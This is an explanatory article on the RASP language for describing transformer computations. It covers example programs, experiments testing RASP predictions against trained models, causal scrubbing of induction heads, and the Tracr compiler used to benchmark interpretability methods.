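# RASP: writing programs to hypothesize and test how transformers compute

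## The RASP language and how it maps onto a transformer

RASP, short for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, the type of neural network used in current language models. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed it in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) because transformers had no abstract machine comparable to the finite automaton for recurrent networks, an older architecture. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them, much as a recurrent network reads its input one token at a time and updates an internal state. Researchers had extracted automata from trained recurrent networks and used automata to analyze what different recurrent designs can compute. Transformers process all their tokens at once, and to explain how one could solve a task, a researcher had to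 construct the transformer by hand and describe which dimension of its vectors held which partial result.

A RASP program gives the same explanation in a few lines. This is useful to interpretability researchers, who try to find out what trained networks compute internally, because the program is a guess about the mechanism, specific enough that they can test whether it is wrong.

### The parts of a transformer and their counterparts

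A transformer first turns each token of its input (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) into a vector that also encodes the token's position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the computation in terms of a residual stream, the vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. In each layer, attention heads move information between positions, and then an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) transforms the vector at each position separately.

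Inside a head, each position i produces a query vector qᵢ, and each position j produces a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. The head scores every pair of positions by the dot product qᵢ·kⱼ, up to a scaling factor. A softmax turns the scores for each query into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output at position i is the weighted average of the value vectors. The weights form a square matrix, the attention pattern, with one row per query and one column per key.

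| Part of the transformer | What it does | RASP counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Input embedding | supplies each token and its position | `tokens` and `indices` |
| Residual stream | carries intermediate results | sequences of values (s-ops) |
| MLP | transforms each position separately | elementwise operation |
| Attention pattern | sets which positions each position reads | selector |
| Attention head | averages values from those positions | `select` followed by `aggregate` |

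The pairings are approximate, and *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which presents a compiler from RASP programs to transformer weights, qualifies each one with "roughly". The largest simplification is in the attention pattern. A selector only marks each pair of positions true or false, while a real head can spread its weight in any proportion. A true entry stands for a high score and a false one for a strongly negative score, so softmax divides the weight evenly among the true entries in a row. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still uses the same mapping.

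A transformer returns a sequence exactly as long as its input. Chatbots generate text with a loop outside the transformer that appends a new token and runs the model again, according to the slides of a practical session on RASP, also titled *Thinking Like Transformers*. RASP describes the encoder variety of transformer, in which every position can read every other, whereas in most text-generating models a position can read only itself and earlier positions.

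### The primitives

Every variable in a RASP program is one of two kinds of function. An s-op, or sequence operator, maps an input of n tokens to a sequence of n values, and a selector maps it to an n × n matrix of true/false entries.

Two s-ops come directly from the input. For the input "stop", `tokens` gives [s, t, o, p] and `indices` gives [0, 1, 2, 3]. A constant such as 1 is also an s-op, with the same value at every position.

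Elementwise operations work on each position separately. On the same word, `10 * (indices + 1)` gives [10, 20, 30, 40], and `tokens == "o"` gives [F, F, T, F]. The function `indicator` turns true and false into 1 and 0.

`select` takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a comparison. It returns the selector whose entry in row i and column j is true when the comparison holds between key j and query i. So `before = select(indices, indices, <)` marks, for each position, all the positions ahead of it in the word:

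| Query (row) / key (column) | s, 0 | t, 1 | o, 2 | p, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s, 0** | F | F | F | F |
| **t, 1** | T | F | F | F |
| **o, 2** | T | T | F | F |
| **p, 3** | T | T | T | F |

(One formula in the overview of the 2021 paper has the two indices the other way round. Its worked examples all keep queries as rows.)

`aggregate` takes a selector S and a sequence of values v, and averages the values that each row of S selects. The result at position i is Σⱼ Sᵢⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ. With the selector above and the values [10, 20, 30, 40], the output is [0, 10, 15, 20]. The first row selects nothing, so it returns a default, here 0. When a row selects exactly one position, RASP copies the value at that position, so a program can move letters as well as numbers.

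`selector_width` counts the true entries in each row, so `selector_width(before)` gives [0, 1, 2, 3]. It is built from `select` and `aggregate`, with a trick that the histogram program below uses.

### Reversing a sequence

To reverse a word, each position must fetch the token that is equally far from the other end, which requires the input length n. Attention averages values, so the program can find n by giving position 0 the value 1 and every other position the value 0. The average over all n positions is then 1/n, and its inverse is n. Giving every position the value 1 wouldn't work because the average would be 1 for any length.

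```
all     = select(1, 1, ==);
share   = aggregate(all, indicator(indices == 0));
len     = 1 / share;
mirror  = len - indices - 1;
flip    = select(indices, mirror, ==);
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens);
```

On "stop", the indicator is [1, 0, 0, 0] and every entry of `all` is true, so `share` is 1/4 at each position and `len` is 4. Subtracting the index and 1 from `len` gives `mirror` = [3, 2, 1, 0]. The selector `flip` compares these values, as queries, with the indices, as keys. Its only true entry in row 0 is in column 3, in row 1 column 2, in row 2 column 1, and in row 3 column 0. Aggregating the tokens with `flip` therefore copies p to position 0, o to 1, t to 2 and s to 3, which spells "pots".

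### Counting with a beginning-of-sequence token

A histogram program labels each token with the number of times it occurs in the input. The selector is easy to write, since `select(tokens, tokens, ==)` points each position at every copy of its own token. Getting a count from it is harder, because you can't tell from an average alone how many values were averaged. The length trick does not carry over directly, because each position now reads a different set of positions, and no single position is in all of those sets.

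A beginning-of-sequence token, or BOS token, supplies one. It is a marker at position 0 that carries no content of its own. The program makes every position read the marker in addition to its matching tokens:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==);
both  = same or select(indices, 0, ==);
share = aggregate(both, indicator(indices == 0));
hist  = 1 / share - 1;
```

A head that divides its attention evenly between BOS and w matching tokens puts a weight of 1/(1+w) on BOS. Only BOS sends a 1, so that weight is also the head's output. The MLP inverts it and subtracts 1, which leaves w. For the word "banana" after a BOS token, the numbers are:

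| Token | Matches (w) | Weight on BOS | Inverse | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| a | 3 | 1/4 | 4 | 3 |
| n | 2 | 1/3 | 3 | 2 |

So the letters of "banana" receive 1, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3. The formula gives 0 at the marker's position, where the correct output, as Weiss and colleagues define the task, is the marker itself.

Without a BOS token, position 0 holds an ordinary token, which may or may not belong in the count. The program then needs a second head that reads only position 0, and only where the original selector includes it. This head outputs 1 if position 0 is included and 0 otherwise, and adding its output corrects the count. In "banana" without BOS, the b at position 0 gets 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, and each n gets 3 − 1 + 0 = 2.

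Other researchers had noticed that many heads in the language model BERT attend to separator tokens, and had guessed that a head does so when it has nothing to do. Based on this program, Weiss and colleagues suggest that separators could also serve as a neutral reference point for counting. The program establishes only that a transformer could use separators this way, not that BERT does.

A neutral position also helps when a RASP selector chooses nothing in a row. A real head must still attend to something, because its softmax weights always sum to 1. Lindner and colleagues therefore require a BOS token in their version of RASP, and a head attends to it when nothing else matches.

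### Counting layers and heads

A RASP program implies a size for the transformer that would run it. Each `aggregate` is one attention head, except that two aggregates in the same layer with the same selector can share a head. A head must be in a later layer than any head whose output it uses in its keys, queries or values. Elementwise operations go into the MLP of the earliest layer where all their inputs exist.

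For `reverse`, the first layer's head averages the indicator, and its MLP inverts the average and computes `mirror`. The second head uses `mirror` as its queries, so it must come in a later layer. The program therefore needs two layers with one head each. The paper reports this as two layers and one head because it counts the heads in the widest layer, not the total. The histogram with BOS has a single `aggregate` that depends only on the input, and the MLP in the same layer can do the inversion, so the program needs one layer and one head. Without BOS, the histogram needs two heads, but both depend only on the input, so they can run in parallel in one layer.

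A longer program, the double histogram, has both kinds of dependency. For each token, it reports how many distinct tokens occur as often as that token does. For a BOS token followed by "aabbc", each a and each b should get 2, and c should get 1. In the first layer, one head computes the ordinary histogram, and another checks whether the same token has already appeared, so that the program can count each distinct token once. The final count compares histogram values, which are available only after the first layer, so the program needs two layers and three heads in total.

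These counts assume that simple facts about a single position, such as whether its index is 0, are available from the start, which is reasonable because an embedding table could supply them. The compiler that Lindner and colleagues built does not use the embedding table this way. In their program for the fraction of earlier tokens that are "x", the first attention component does nothing, the first MLP computes which tokens are "x", and the second layer computes the average.

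The number of layers and heads is also a property of the program rather than the task. The practical session *Thinking Like Transformers* includes another correct way to compute length, which finds the one position with no successor and then looks up its index. The second step depends on the first, so this method takes two layers, while the averaging trick takes one. A RASP program therefore gives an upper bound on the layers and heads that a task requires, and a better program may lower it. Experiments are needed to determine how well the bound holds for transformers that learn these tasks from data.

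### What the language forbids

A transformer runs each of its layers once and then stops. RASP therefore has no loops that depend on the input, and a program's full list of operations is fixed before any input arrives. Many familiar algorithms have to be redesigned to fit this rule. Schoolbook addition, for example, is a loop that works from right to left and passes carries along. In *Thinking Like Transformers* (a 2023 blog post that shares the paper's title), Rush and Weiss build a six-layer program that adds two numbers of any length without a loop. In 683 + 345, the columns sum to 9, 12 and 8. The 12 sends a carry to its left and the 8 does not, whether or not they receive one. The 9 sends a carry only if it receives one. The program marks columns that sum to 9 as undecided, and then each undecided column copies the answer from the nearest decided column to its right, all in parallel.

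Finding the "nearest" position is limited by the other main restriction, which is that a selector judges each pair of positions by comparing one key with one query. The restriction exists because an attention score is the dot product of those two vectors. Comparing a pair can't show whether a position is the nearest of its kind, because that depends on what lies in between. The addition program therefore uses an extra layer to number the decided places from left to right with a running count. An undecided place with c decided places to its left then selects the one numbered c + 1, which requires only a test of equality.

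RASP is more restrictive than a real transformer here. Softmax can put nearly all of a head's weight on the highest of several scores, so a real head could pick the latest of several matches directly. Weiss and colleagues sketch an additional operation, `select_best`, to capture this. Their example is a program that checks two kinds of brackets and must match every closing bracket with its opening one. The program needs three layers of one head each with `select_best`, but four layers with up to two heads each in pure RASP.

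RASP also lets a programmer combine selectors freely with `and`, `or` and `not`. Lindner and colleagues point out that such combinations have no natural analogue in attention, and their compiler does not accept them. A single head can handle the `or` in the histogram by giving a high score to both matching tokens and the marker, but a condition on four different sequences does not fit easily into one head.

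RASP allows any elementwise operation, because a classic theorem shows that an MLP with enough hidden units can approximate practically any function. The number of units needed can be large, however, and RASP's layer and head counts don't reflect how wide or how precise the network must be. For example, the inversion in the histogram adds nothing to either count, yet to distinguish 99 matches from 100, a network has to separate 1/100 from 1/101, which differ by about 0.0001.

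### Tools for running RASP

The original interpreter is *RASP* (2021), hosted on GitHub by the account tech-srl. After each line the user types, it prints the resulting sequence or selector for a sample input ("hello" by default), so mistakes in a selector show up at once. The command `draw(reverse, "stop")` shows how the program `reverse` is laid out in layers and heads for the input "stop". A file of examples contains the programs from the paper.

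Rush and Weiss's version, RASPy, runs inside ordinary Python and expresses a selector as a comparison between a key and a query, as in `key(tokens) == query(tokens)`. RASPy sums the selected values, whereas RASP averages them. Summing makes programs shorter, since length is a sum of 1s and the histogram needs no BOS token. But attention in a transformer averages, so the blog post *Thinking Like Transformers* cautions that RASPy may understate the number of layers by a factor of two.

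## Writing a program as a hypothesis and testing it on a trained model

A trained model may produce the same outputs as a RASP program by a different method, so the program is only a hypothesis about that model until someone tests it. To test it, a researcher can state the task exactly, write a program that solves it, and then write a second program that solves it differently. The researcher can then list the predictions about the model that follow from each and run experiments that could tell the two programs apart.

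### Two programs for one copying task

Language models often have to continue a sequence that has appeared before. In a simplified version of this task, the model outputs a token at each position. If the current token appeared earlier, the correct output is the token that followed it there. Otherwise, the correct output is a dash. Each position can read only itself and earlier positions, as in most text-generating models.

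In one program, each position first fetches the previous token and stores it. The current position then finds the position whose stored token matches the current token, and copies the token at that position.

```
past = select(indices, indices, <=);
prev = aggregate(select(indices, indices - 1, ==), tokens, "-");
next = aggregate(select(prev, tokens, ==) and past, tokens, "-");
```

The selector `past` expresses the rule against reading ahead. A text-generating model enforces that rule anyway, so `past` needs no extra head. The dash is the default for rows that select nothing. On "a b c a", the program gives:

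| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | a | b | c | a |
| `prev` | - | a | b | c |
| Position selected | none | none | none | 1 |
| `next` | - | - | - | b |

On "a b c a d a", the stored tokens are [-, a, b, c, a, d]. The final a matches positions 1 and 4, which hold b and d. The average of b and d isn't a letter, so the program doesn't specify a prediction. A real head that split its attention evenly would raise the probability of both letters, while one that attended mostly to the latest match would predict d. The hypothesis must specify one of these behaviors before such inputs can test it.

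A rival program works with positions instead of stored tokens. It finds the position where the current token appeared earlier, adds 1, and reads the token there.

```
before = select(indices, indices, <);
place  = aggregate(select(tokens, tokens, ==) and before, indices, -2);
next   = aggregate(select(indices, place + 1, ==), tokens, "-");
```

On "a b c a", the final a finds its earlier copy at position 0 and reads position 1, which again gives b. (The default of -2 makes a token with no earlier copy point to a position that doesn't exist.) The programs always agree when the current token has at most one earlier copy, but they make different predictions about the inside of the model:

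| | Stored-token program | Position program |
|---|---|---|
| Size | two layers, one head each | two layers, one head each |
| First head reads | the previous position | earlier copies of the current token |
| Stored after the first layer, on "a b c a" | the letter a, at position 1 | the number 0, at position 3 |
| Second head reads, from the final a | position 1 | position 1 |
| On "a b c a d a" | positions 1 and 4 tie | the average index, 1.5, leads to position 2.5 |

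The evidence that could favor one program over the other is in the first head, the stored values and the errors on repeated tokens. The second head's attention wouldn't favor either program, nor would showing that a one-layer model fails at the task. Nanda, in *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers*, similarly advises newcomers to ask what the world would look like if a claim were true and if it were false, and what evidence would change their minds. The list doesn't mention RASP, but it recommends working out why this kind of copying is too hard for a one-layer model. The stored-token program shows why, because the second head's keys are the first head's output.

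### The 2021 experiments

Weiss and colleagues ran the first test of RASP's predictions. For each of eight tasks, they wrote a program, determined how many layers and heads it needs, and trained four transformers of that size with different learning-rate settings. Each model trained for 100 epochs on 50,000 sequences of up to 100 tokens. The training data contained inputs and correct outputs, but no information about the program.

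Besides reversal and the histograms, the tasks included sorting and "most frequent", which lists the distinct tokens from most to least common. In two bracket tasks, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2, the model labels each prefix of the input as balanced, incomplete but still legal, or illegal. The researchers also trained smaller models to test whether the predicted size was necessary as well as sufficient. They then compared the attention patterns of the full-sized models with the selectors in the programs.

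| Task | Predicted layers, heads per layer | Best accuracy (%) | Average accuracy (%) | Average with one layer fewer (%) | Attention matches? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 2, 1 | 99.99 | 99.9 | 23.1 | partly |
| Histogram, BOS | 1, 1 | 100 | – | – | yes |
| Histogram, no BOS | 1, 2 | 99.97 | 99.9 | – | no |
| Double histogram | 2, 2 | 99.58 | 99.0 | 40.5 | no |
| Sort | 2, 1 | 99.96 | 99.8 | 99.0 | no |
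| Most frequent | 3, 2 | 95.99 | 93.9 | 84.0 | no |
| Dyck-1 | 2, 1 | 99.67 | 99.3 | 96.9 | no |
| Dyck-2 (with `select_best`) | 3, 1 | 99.85 | 99.7 | 98.8 | no |

The best model exceeded 99.5% accuracy on seven of the eight tasks, so the predicted size was enough in practice for those tasks at the lengths tested. The evidence that the size is necessary is more mixed. Accuracy on reverse dropped sharply without the second layer. Weiss and colleagues saw the same in a 2025 practical session, where two layers reached 99.6% after 20 epochs and one layer reached only 39.6% after 50. On the bracket tasks, shrinking the model lowered accuracy by at most a few points.

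Removing a layer also removes its heads, so the researchers trained other models with one layer fewer but twice as many heads per layer and a wider embedding. Accuracy on double histogram then recovered from 40.5% to 83.5%, so the lost depth explains only part of the drop. A small model's failure is weaker evidence than a large model's success, because training can fail to find a solution that exists.

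Transformers trained to sort barely needed the second layer that the RASP program predicted. In that program, one head counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, which gives the token's final position, and a second head moves it there. For "dkhs", the counts are 0, 2, 1 and 3, which gives "dhks". The program works for any alphabet, but the training data had only 100 different tokens. Weiss and colleagues infer from the one-layer models' fairly uniform attention that these models learned a bucket sort, in which one head reads every position to compute how often each of the 100 tokens occurs. Each position can then work out its own output from these counts. If there are two a's and one b, the first two positions output a and the third outputs b. RASP can also express this method, with one layer and one head. The two-layer prediction came from the choice of program, and including the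 alphabet size in the task statement might have suggested the one-layer program.

The model trained on reverse matched its program only in part. Its second head read the opposite end of the input, as the selector `flip` does. The program's first head reads all positions evenly to compute the length, but the trained head gave more weight to the last position. Its attention scores may have risen with position, so that softmax gave the last position the most weight and the head could copy its index. The experiment did not establish this, and pure RASP cannot express such a mechanism directly.

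Only the transformer trained on the histogram task with a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token clearly matched its program. In 2023, students in a course at Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, reviewed the paper by Weiss and colleagues and asked how often ordinary training finds the RASP solution. They proposed generating random programs, training transformers of matching size from many random starting points, and counting how many matched their programs.

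### Training a model to follow the program

Weiss and colleagues also asked whether a transformer can follow a given program if training pushes it to. Their main example was the double histogram, the count of equally frequent distinct tokens. With a BOS token, the program is:

```
same  = select(tokens, tokens, ==);
hist  = selector_width(same);
seen  = aggregate(same and select(indices, indices, <), 1, 0) > 0;
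peers = select(hist, hist, ==) and select(seen, False, ==);
hist2 = selector_width(peers);
```

`seen` marks repeats of an earlier token, so that `peers` can select just one position for each distinct token with an equal count. For "aabbc" after the marker, the values are:

| Token | a | a | b | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `hist` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| `seen` | F | T | F | T | F |
| Selected by `peers` | first a, first b | first a, first b | first a, first b | first a, first b | c |
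| `hist2` | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The researchers added a second term to the training loss that penalized the squared difference between each head's attention and the pattern the program prescribes. They trained one model this way on each of three tasks for 250 epochs. Accuracy reached 99.9% on double histogram, 99.0% on sort and 99.9% on most frequent, and the attention maps closely resembled the program's selectors.

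So a transformer of the predicted size can reproduce the program's attention and solve the task. The double histogram results suggest that it wouldn't do so without attention supervision, since unsupervised models of the same size reached up to 99.58% accuracy with attention that didn't match the program's. The improvement on the "most frequent" task, from 95.99%, may not be due to supervision alone, since the supervised model also trained for two and a half times as many epochs.

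### Why a matching attention map is weak evidence

An attention map shows which positions a head reads, but not what the head moves from them or what the MLP does with the result. RASP programs can use a selector with every entry true to compute the length of the input, to count the letter "a", or to count every letter for a bucket sort, so a uniform attention map fits all three programs.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed how serious the problem is even on a simple task in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*. Myopic methods examine one component of a model at a time. Their models read sequences of two types of bracket, nested at most four deep, and predicted the next bracket. The intuitive solution is a stack, in which a head attends to the last unmatched opening bracket because that bracket determines which closing bracket may follow. Earlier researchers had reported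 this pattern in trained transformers.

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer. All predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their second-layer attention maps did not look like a stack. The maps also depended heavily on the random starting weights. Across 40 sets of starting weights, the average squared difference between two maps on a sample input was 2.20 with a position encoding and 2.27 without one, compared with 2.85 for random maps.

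They also proved that a two-layer transformer can solve the task with completely uniform attention. Attention can be this uninformative because, in their general construction, the first layer gives each bracket a vector that encodes its type and depth. When the second layer combines these vectors, each closing bracket cancels its opening partner. Only the unmatched opening brackets remain, and the MLP determines which one to close next. When they fixed the attention to be uniform and trained the rest of the model, it reached over 99% accuracy.

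Attention can also look meaningful when it isn't. Wen and colleagues trained some models to copy their input. In a one-layer model with over 90% accuracy, the only head seemed to attend just to closing brackets. This pattern is irrelevant to copying, which the model can do by passing each token along the residual stream. The researchers make an exception for transformers trained specifically to follow an algorithm, as in the attention-supervision experiment. They also accept that work on whole circuits can explain a particular model.

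### Interventions and the induction heads

An intervention changes an activation inside the model, so it can test what information the model uses as well as where it attends. For "a b c a", if the stored-token program is right, replacing the a stored at position 1 with another letter will stop the model from predicting b. If the position program is right, that change will have no effect, but replacing the 0 stored at the final a with a 1 will make the model predict c. A more demanding intervention replaces part of the model with a handwritten component. In a study of an image model that Nanda describes as a gold standard, researchers wrote the weights of a family of neurons by hand, put them into the circuit and compared its performance with the original's.

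*Causal Scrubbing*, from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, presents a general method of this kind. Any hypothesis about a mechanism implies that some activations don't matter for the behavior it explains. The researchers replace those activations with ones from a different input and check whether the behavior persists.

They applied the method to induction heads, the attention heads that Elhage and colleagues had found to perform the copying task above. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes the tests, which used a language model with two layers of eight heads and no MLPs. The researchers identified two induction heads in the second layer and one head in the first layer that mostly attends to the previous token. They then selected text ending in a token where induction tends to help.

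The model's loss on this text was 0.160 (lower is better). When the induction heads received an unrelated sequence, the loss rose to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 gap that the model recovers when the induction heads get only the information that is important under the hypothesis. The first hypothesis was essentially the stored-token program, in which queries and values come from the current token alone, and keys come from the previous token through the previous-token head. The researchers then revised it four times.

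| Information available to the induction heads | Queries (%) | Keys (%) | Values (%) | All together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored-token program | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
| Adds the average effect of first-layer heads on the current and previous tokens | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Adds the token two places back, for queries and keys | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Adds the full output of four first-layer heads, for queries and keys | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
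| Replaces that full output with a simpler account of three heads, for queries only | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |

The neat program was partly right, but it recovered only about a third of the gap. It didn't account for the induction heads matching on more than one token. The model splits "Dursley" into " D", "urs" and "ley", so when "Durs" comes up again, two tokens match the earlier name and both help to predict "ley". The program also left out several first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token and so change the vector the second layer uses to form its queries. The last revision treats three of these heads as if they always attended to the current token itself, which has nearly the same effect on the queries as their full output.

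The highest-scoring hypothesis, at 91%, allowed four heads to pass on everything they computed. The researchers were dissatisfied with it because it was such a weak claim. A hypothesis in which every activation is important would recover the whole gap without explaining anything. They preferred a more specific hypothesis that scored five points lower.

The stored-token program describes only the copying of single tokens. Using later interventions, Bau Lab's *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* separates heads that copy individual tokens from heads that copy whole words or concepts. The test transplants a head's output into a new context. If this raises the probability of both the next token of a copied word and the token after that, the head probably carries the whole word.

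### What RASP cannot express well

Some of what the program missed is hard to write in RASP. The previous-token head in the induction study mostly attended to the previous token, but sometimes attended to the current token or the start marker. A true/false selector can't describe this uneven mix. The first revision of the hypothesis, which relied on average attention, can't be translated directly into selectors either.

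Another difficulty is that a RASP program returns one value at each position, whereas a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An induction head is one of many heads that shift those probabilities, and it may make the right token more likely without making it the top prediction. A program that expressed this would have to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, and would be too long to read at a glance. Weiss and colleagues don't expect anyone to write a language model in RASP. They intend it for algorithms that people can already write in ordinary code.

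RASP programs also assume that every intermediate result stays available. A real residual stream has a limited number of dimensions, and the students who reviewed the paper point out that later layers may overwrite or delete what earlier ones stored. They add that RASP ignores layer normalization, a rescaling step in most transformers that could undo some of the arithmetic. RASP doesn't estimate how wide the embedding must be, so a program can have the right number of layers and heads and still not fit in the model.

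RASP also doesn't count the work done by elementwise operations, which falls to the MLPs. The bucket sort needs only one head, but its MLP has to turn the frequencies of 100 tokens into the right output for each position. In the bracket construction by Wen and colleagues, the network after the second attention step has six layers, and its width grows with the square of both the number of bracket types and the maximum depth. A program with fewer layers and heads is therefore not always simpler for a transformer to learn, and comparisons of rival programs should include how much work each one leaves to the MLPs.

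## Building transformers with a known mechanism and testing interpretability methods on them

In the tests on induction heads, even the highest-scoring hypothesis could have described the wrong mechanism, because nobody knew independently how the model worked. Lindner and colleagues compare this to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape. Their compiler, Tracr, constructs a transformer's weights directly from a RASP program, without training, so its mechanism is known. A researcher can then apply an interpretability method to the compiled model and check the result against the program.

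### From program to weights

The main example is a program for the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", including the current one:

```
is_x       = (tokens == "x");
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=);
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x);
```

Tracr compiles it in six steps:

1. It traces the program into a graph that starts from `tokens` and `indices`, ends at `frac_prevs`, and has a node for each operation.
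2. It lists the values each node can take. The list is finite because the user fixes the vocabulary and the maximum length in advance. With the vocabulary {x, y} and three positions, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
3. It translates each node separately into an MLP or an attention head, following the usual correspondence between RASP and transformers.
4. It assigns these blocks to layers, so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. The rules of thumb it uses for this always give a correct order, but sometimes more layers than necessary.
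5. It gives every s-op its own dimensions in the residual stream and reserves them for the whole depth of the network.
6. It merges the blocks that run in parallel and writes out the weight matrices of a standard transformer.

For a vocabulary of a, b, c and x, the compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Six hold the token (the four letters, the BOS marker and a padding token), five hold the position, and one always holds the constant 1. The last two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. On the input "xacx", the layers write the following:

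| Component | Writes to | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention layer | nothing | | | | |
| First MLP | `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention layer | `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second MLP | nothing | | | | |

At the final x, the head averages 1, 0, 0 and 1, which gives 1/2. The model has two idle components because the architecture always alternates attention and MLPs, starting with attention.

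### Choices a user makes or inherits

The user has to decide whether the model stores each s-op as categorical or numerical. A categorical s-op gets one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical s-op gets a single dimension that holds the number. Categorical is the default, and Tracr requires it for anything a selector compares, such as `indices` in the example. But `is_x` has to be numerical because the head averages it. A head can move categorical values only if it reads at most one position at a time, since reading several would blend their codes.

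Tracr assigns an attention score of 1 to a selected pair, 0 to an unselected pair and 1/2 to the compulsory BOS token, then multiplies these scores by 100. After the softmax, a selected position outweighs BOS by a factor of e⁵⁰ and an unselected position by e¹⁰⁰, so the head divides its attention almost exactly as RASP specifies. When a row selects nothing, the score of 1/2 sends almost all the attention to BOS. For `selector_width`, Tracr raises the BOS score to 1 so that BOS always gets the same attention as each selected position, which the counting trick requires.

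Tracr also leaves out layer normalization. By default, every position can attend to every other. Users can turn on causal masking, which stops positions from attending to later ones, but this breaks some programs, such as the length program from the 2021 paper, in which early positions have to attend to later ones.

### Why "and" fits in one head and "or" usually doesn't

If a program combines two selectors that compare different sequences, the simplest way to put both into one head is to add their scores. A pair then scores 2 if both conditions hold, 1 if one holds and 0 if neither does. For `and`, Tracr's scheme needs only a BOS score of 1.5. After the scores are multiplied by 100, pairs that satisfy both conditions far outweigh everything else, and if there are no such pairs, BOS gets nearly all the attention.

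An early draft of the Tracr paper argued that a single head could not do this efficiently. Gurkenglas, a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the argument left out the softmax, which makes the 1s as negligible as the 0s when a 2 is present. Lindner and colleagues corrected the appendix and thanked Gurkenglas in the published version.

The same property of the softmax rules out `or`. Pairs that score 1 and pairs that score 2 should receive equal attention, but the softmax gives almost all of it to the pairs that score 2. The corrected appendix proves that no other choice of scores works, outside some narrow special cases. The histogram program avoids the problem because an ordinary token never matches the BOS marker, so no pair in that token's row satisfies both conditions. Two selectors that compare the same pair of sequences are also easy to combine, because a single comparison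 can express both conditions.

In other cases, an earlier MLP can merge two sequences into one sequence of pairs, and a single selector can then compare the pairs. The merged sequence needs one dimension for every possible pair, so 30 letters and 20 positions would need 600 dimensions. Tracr leaves such rewriting to the user. For example, the original sorting program uses an `or` to break ties between equal tokens. The Tracr version adds a small multiple of the position to each token's value, so ties never arise. With changes like this to a few programs, Tracr can compile a solution to every task in the 2021 paper.

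### Compressing a compiled model

Trained networks seem to store more features than they have dimensions by giving features overlapping directions. This is called superposition, and compiled models don't have it. To introduce it, Lindner and colleagues made every layer read from and write to a narrower residual stream through a single trainable matrix, and kept all other weights fixed. They trained the matrix to make the compressed model match both the original model's final output and its output at each layer.

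The fraction model shrank from 14 dimensions to 6 with essentially no loss of performance. At 8 dimensions, the matrix kept the features that the task needs (the token x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`), mostly in separate dimensions. It dropped the letters a, b and c and represented the positions in overlapping directions. The token x and `is_x` also overlapped, which makes sense because they carry nearly the same information.

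A compressed sorting model matched its original less closely. Its accuracy was nearly perfect, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The difference came from the variable for each token's target position, which the compiled model stores categorically but the compressed model appeared to store as a single number. So the program no longer describes the compressed model exactly, even though the model was trained to match the original at each layer. Anyone who trains a compiled model to make it more realistic has to check that the program still describes it.

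### Scoring a method against a known circuit

To test a method, a researcher compiles a program into a transformer, runs the method on the transformer without giving the method the program, and compares the result with the known circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) used this test on ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits automatically. ACDC treats a model as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another. Working backward from the model's output, it replaces the value on each edge with the value from a different, "corrupted" input. If the model's output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC deletes the edge.

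The share of true circuit edges that the method keeps and the share of other edges that it wrongly keeps both depend on the threshold. The score is the area under the curve (AUC) that plots the first share against the second as the threshold varies. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Two of the five circuits in the main comparison came from Tracr, one for the fraction program and one for reversal. Researchers had worked out the other three by hand in language models, and Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include some unnecessary edges and miss important ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, later examined one of these three circuits, in GPT-2 small, and found that some components outside it affected the output more than some components inside it.

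On both compiled models, ACDC did poorly when it replaced activations with those from corrupted inputs, but it recovered the circuit perfectly, at any threshold above zero, when it replaced them with zeros. The fraction program shows how corrupted inputs can fail. Its attention depends only on the positions, which are the same in every input, so swapping in the positions from another input changes nothing, even though the program can't run without them. Zeroing them does change the output. However, many researchers distrust zeroing in trained models because it can produce activations that never occur in normal use. The setting that worked better on the compiled models may therefore be the wrong one for the models people want to understand.

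### Training realistic models to follow a known circuit

Gupta and colleagues object that compiled models don't resemble trained ones. Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero, and it has no superposition. Their benchmark, InterpBench, contains 86 transformers, each trained by gradient descent to implement a known circuit. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr model. The other implements a simplified version of the circuit that researchers had proposed for indirect object identification, the task of completing "John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary".

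The new transformer usually has more attention heads than the compiled one. The researchers assign each head in the compiled circuit to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP to the MLP in the same layer, leaving some heads unassigned. They then train the new model with strict interchange intervention training, which uses pairs of inputs, a base and a source. To "swap" a component, they run the model on the base input but give that component the activation it would have on the source input.

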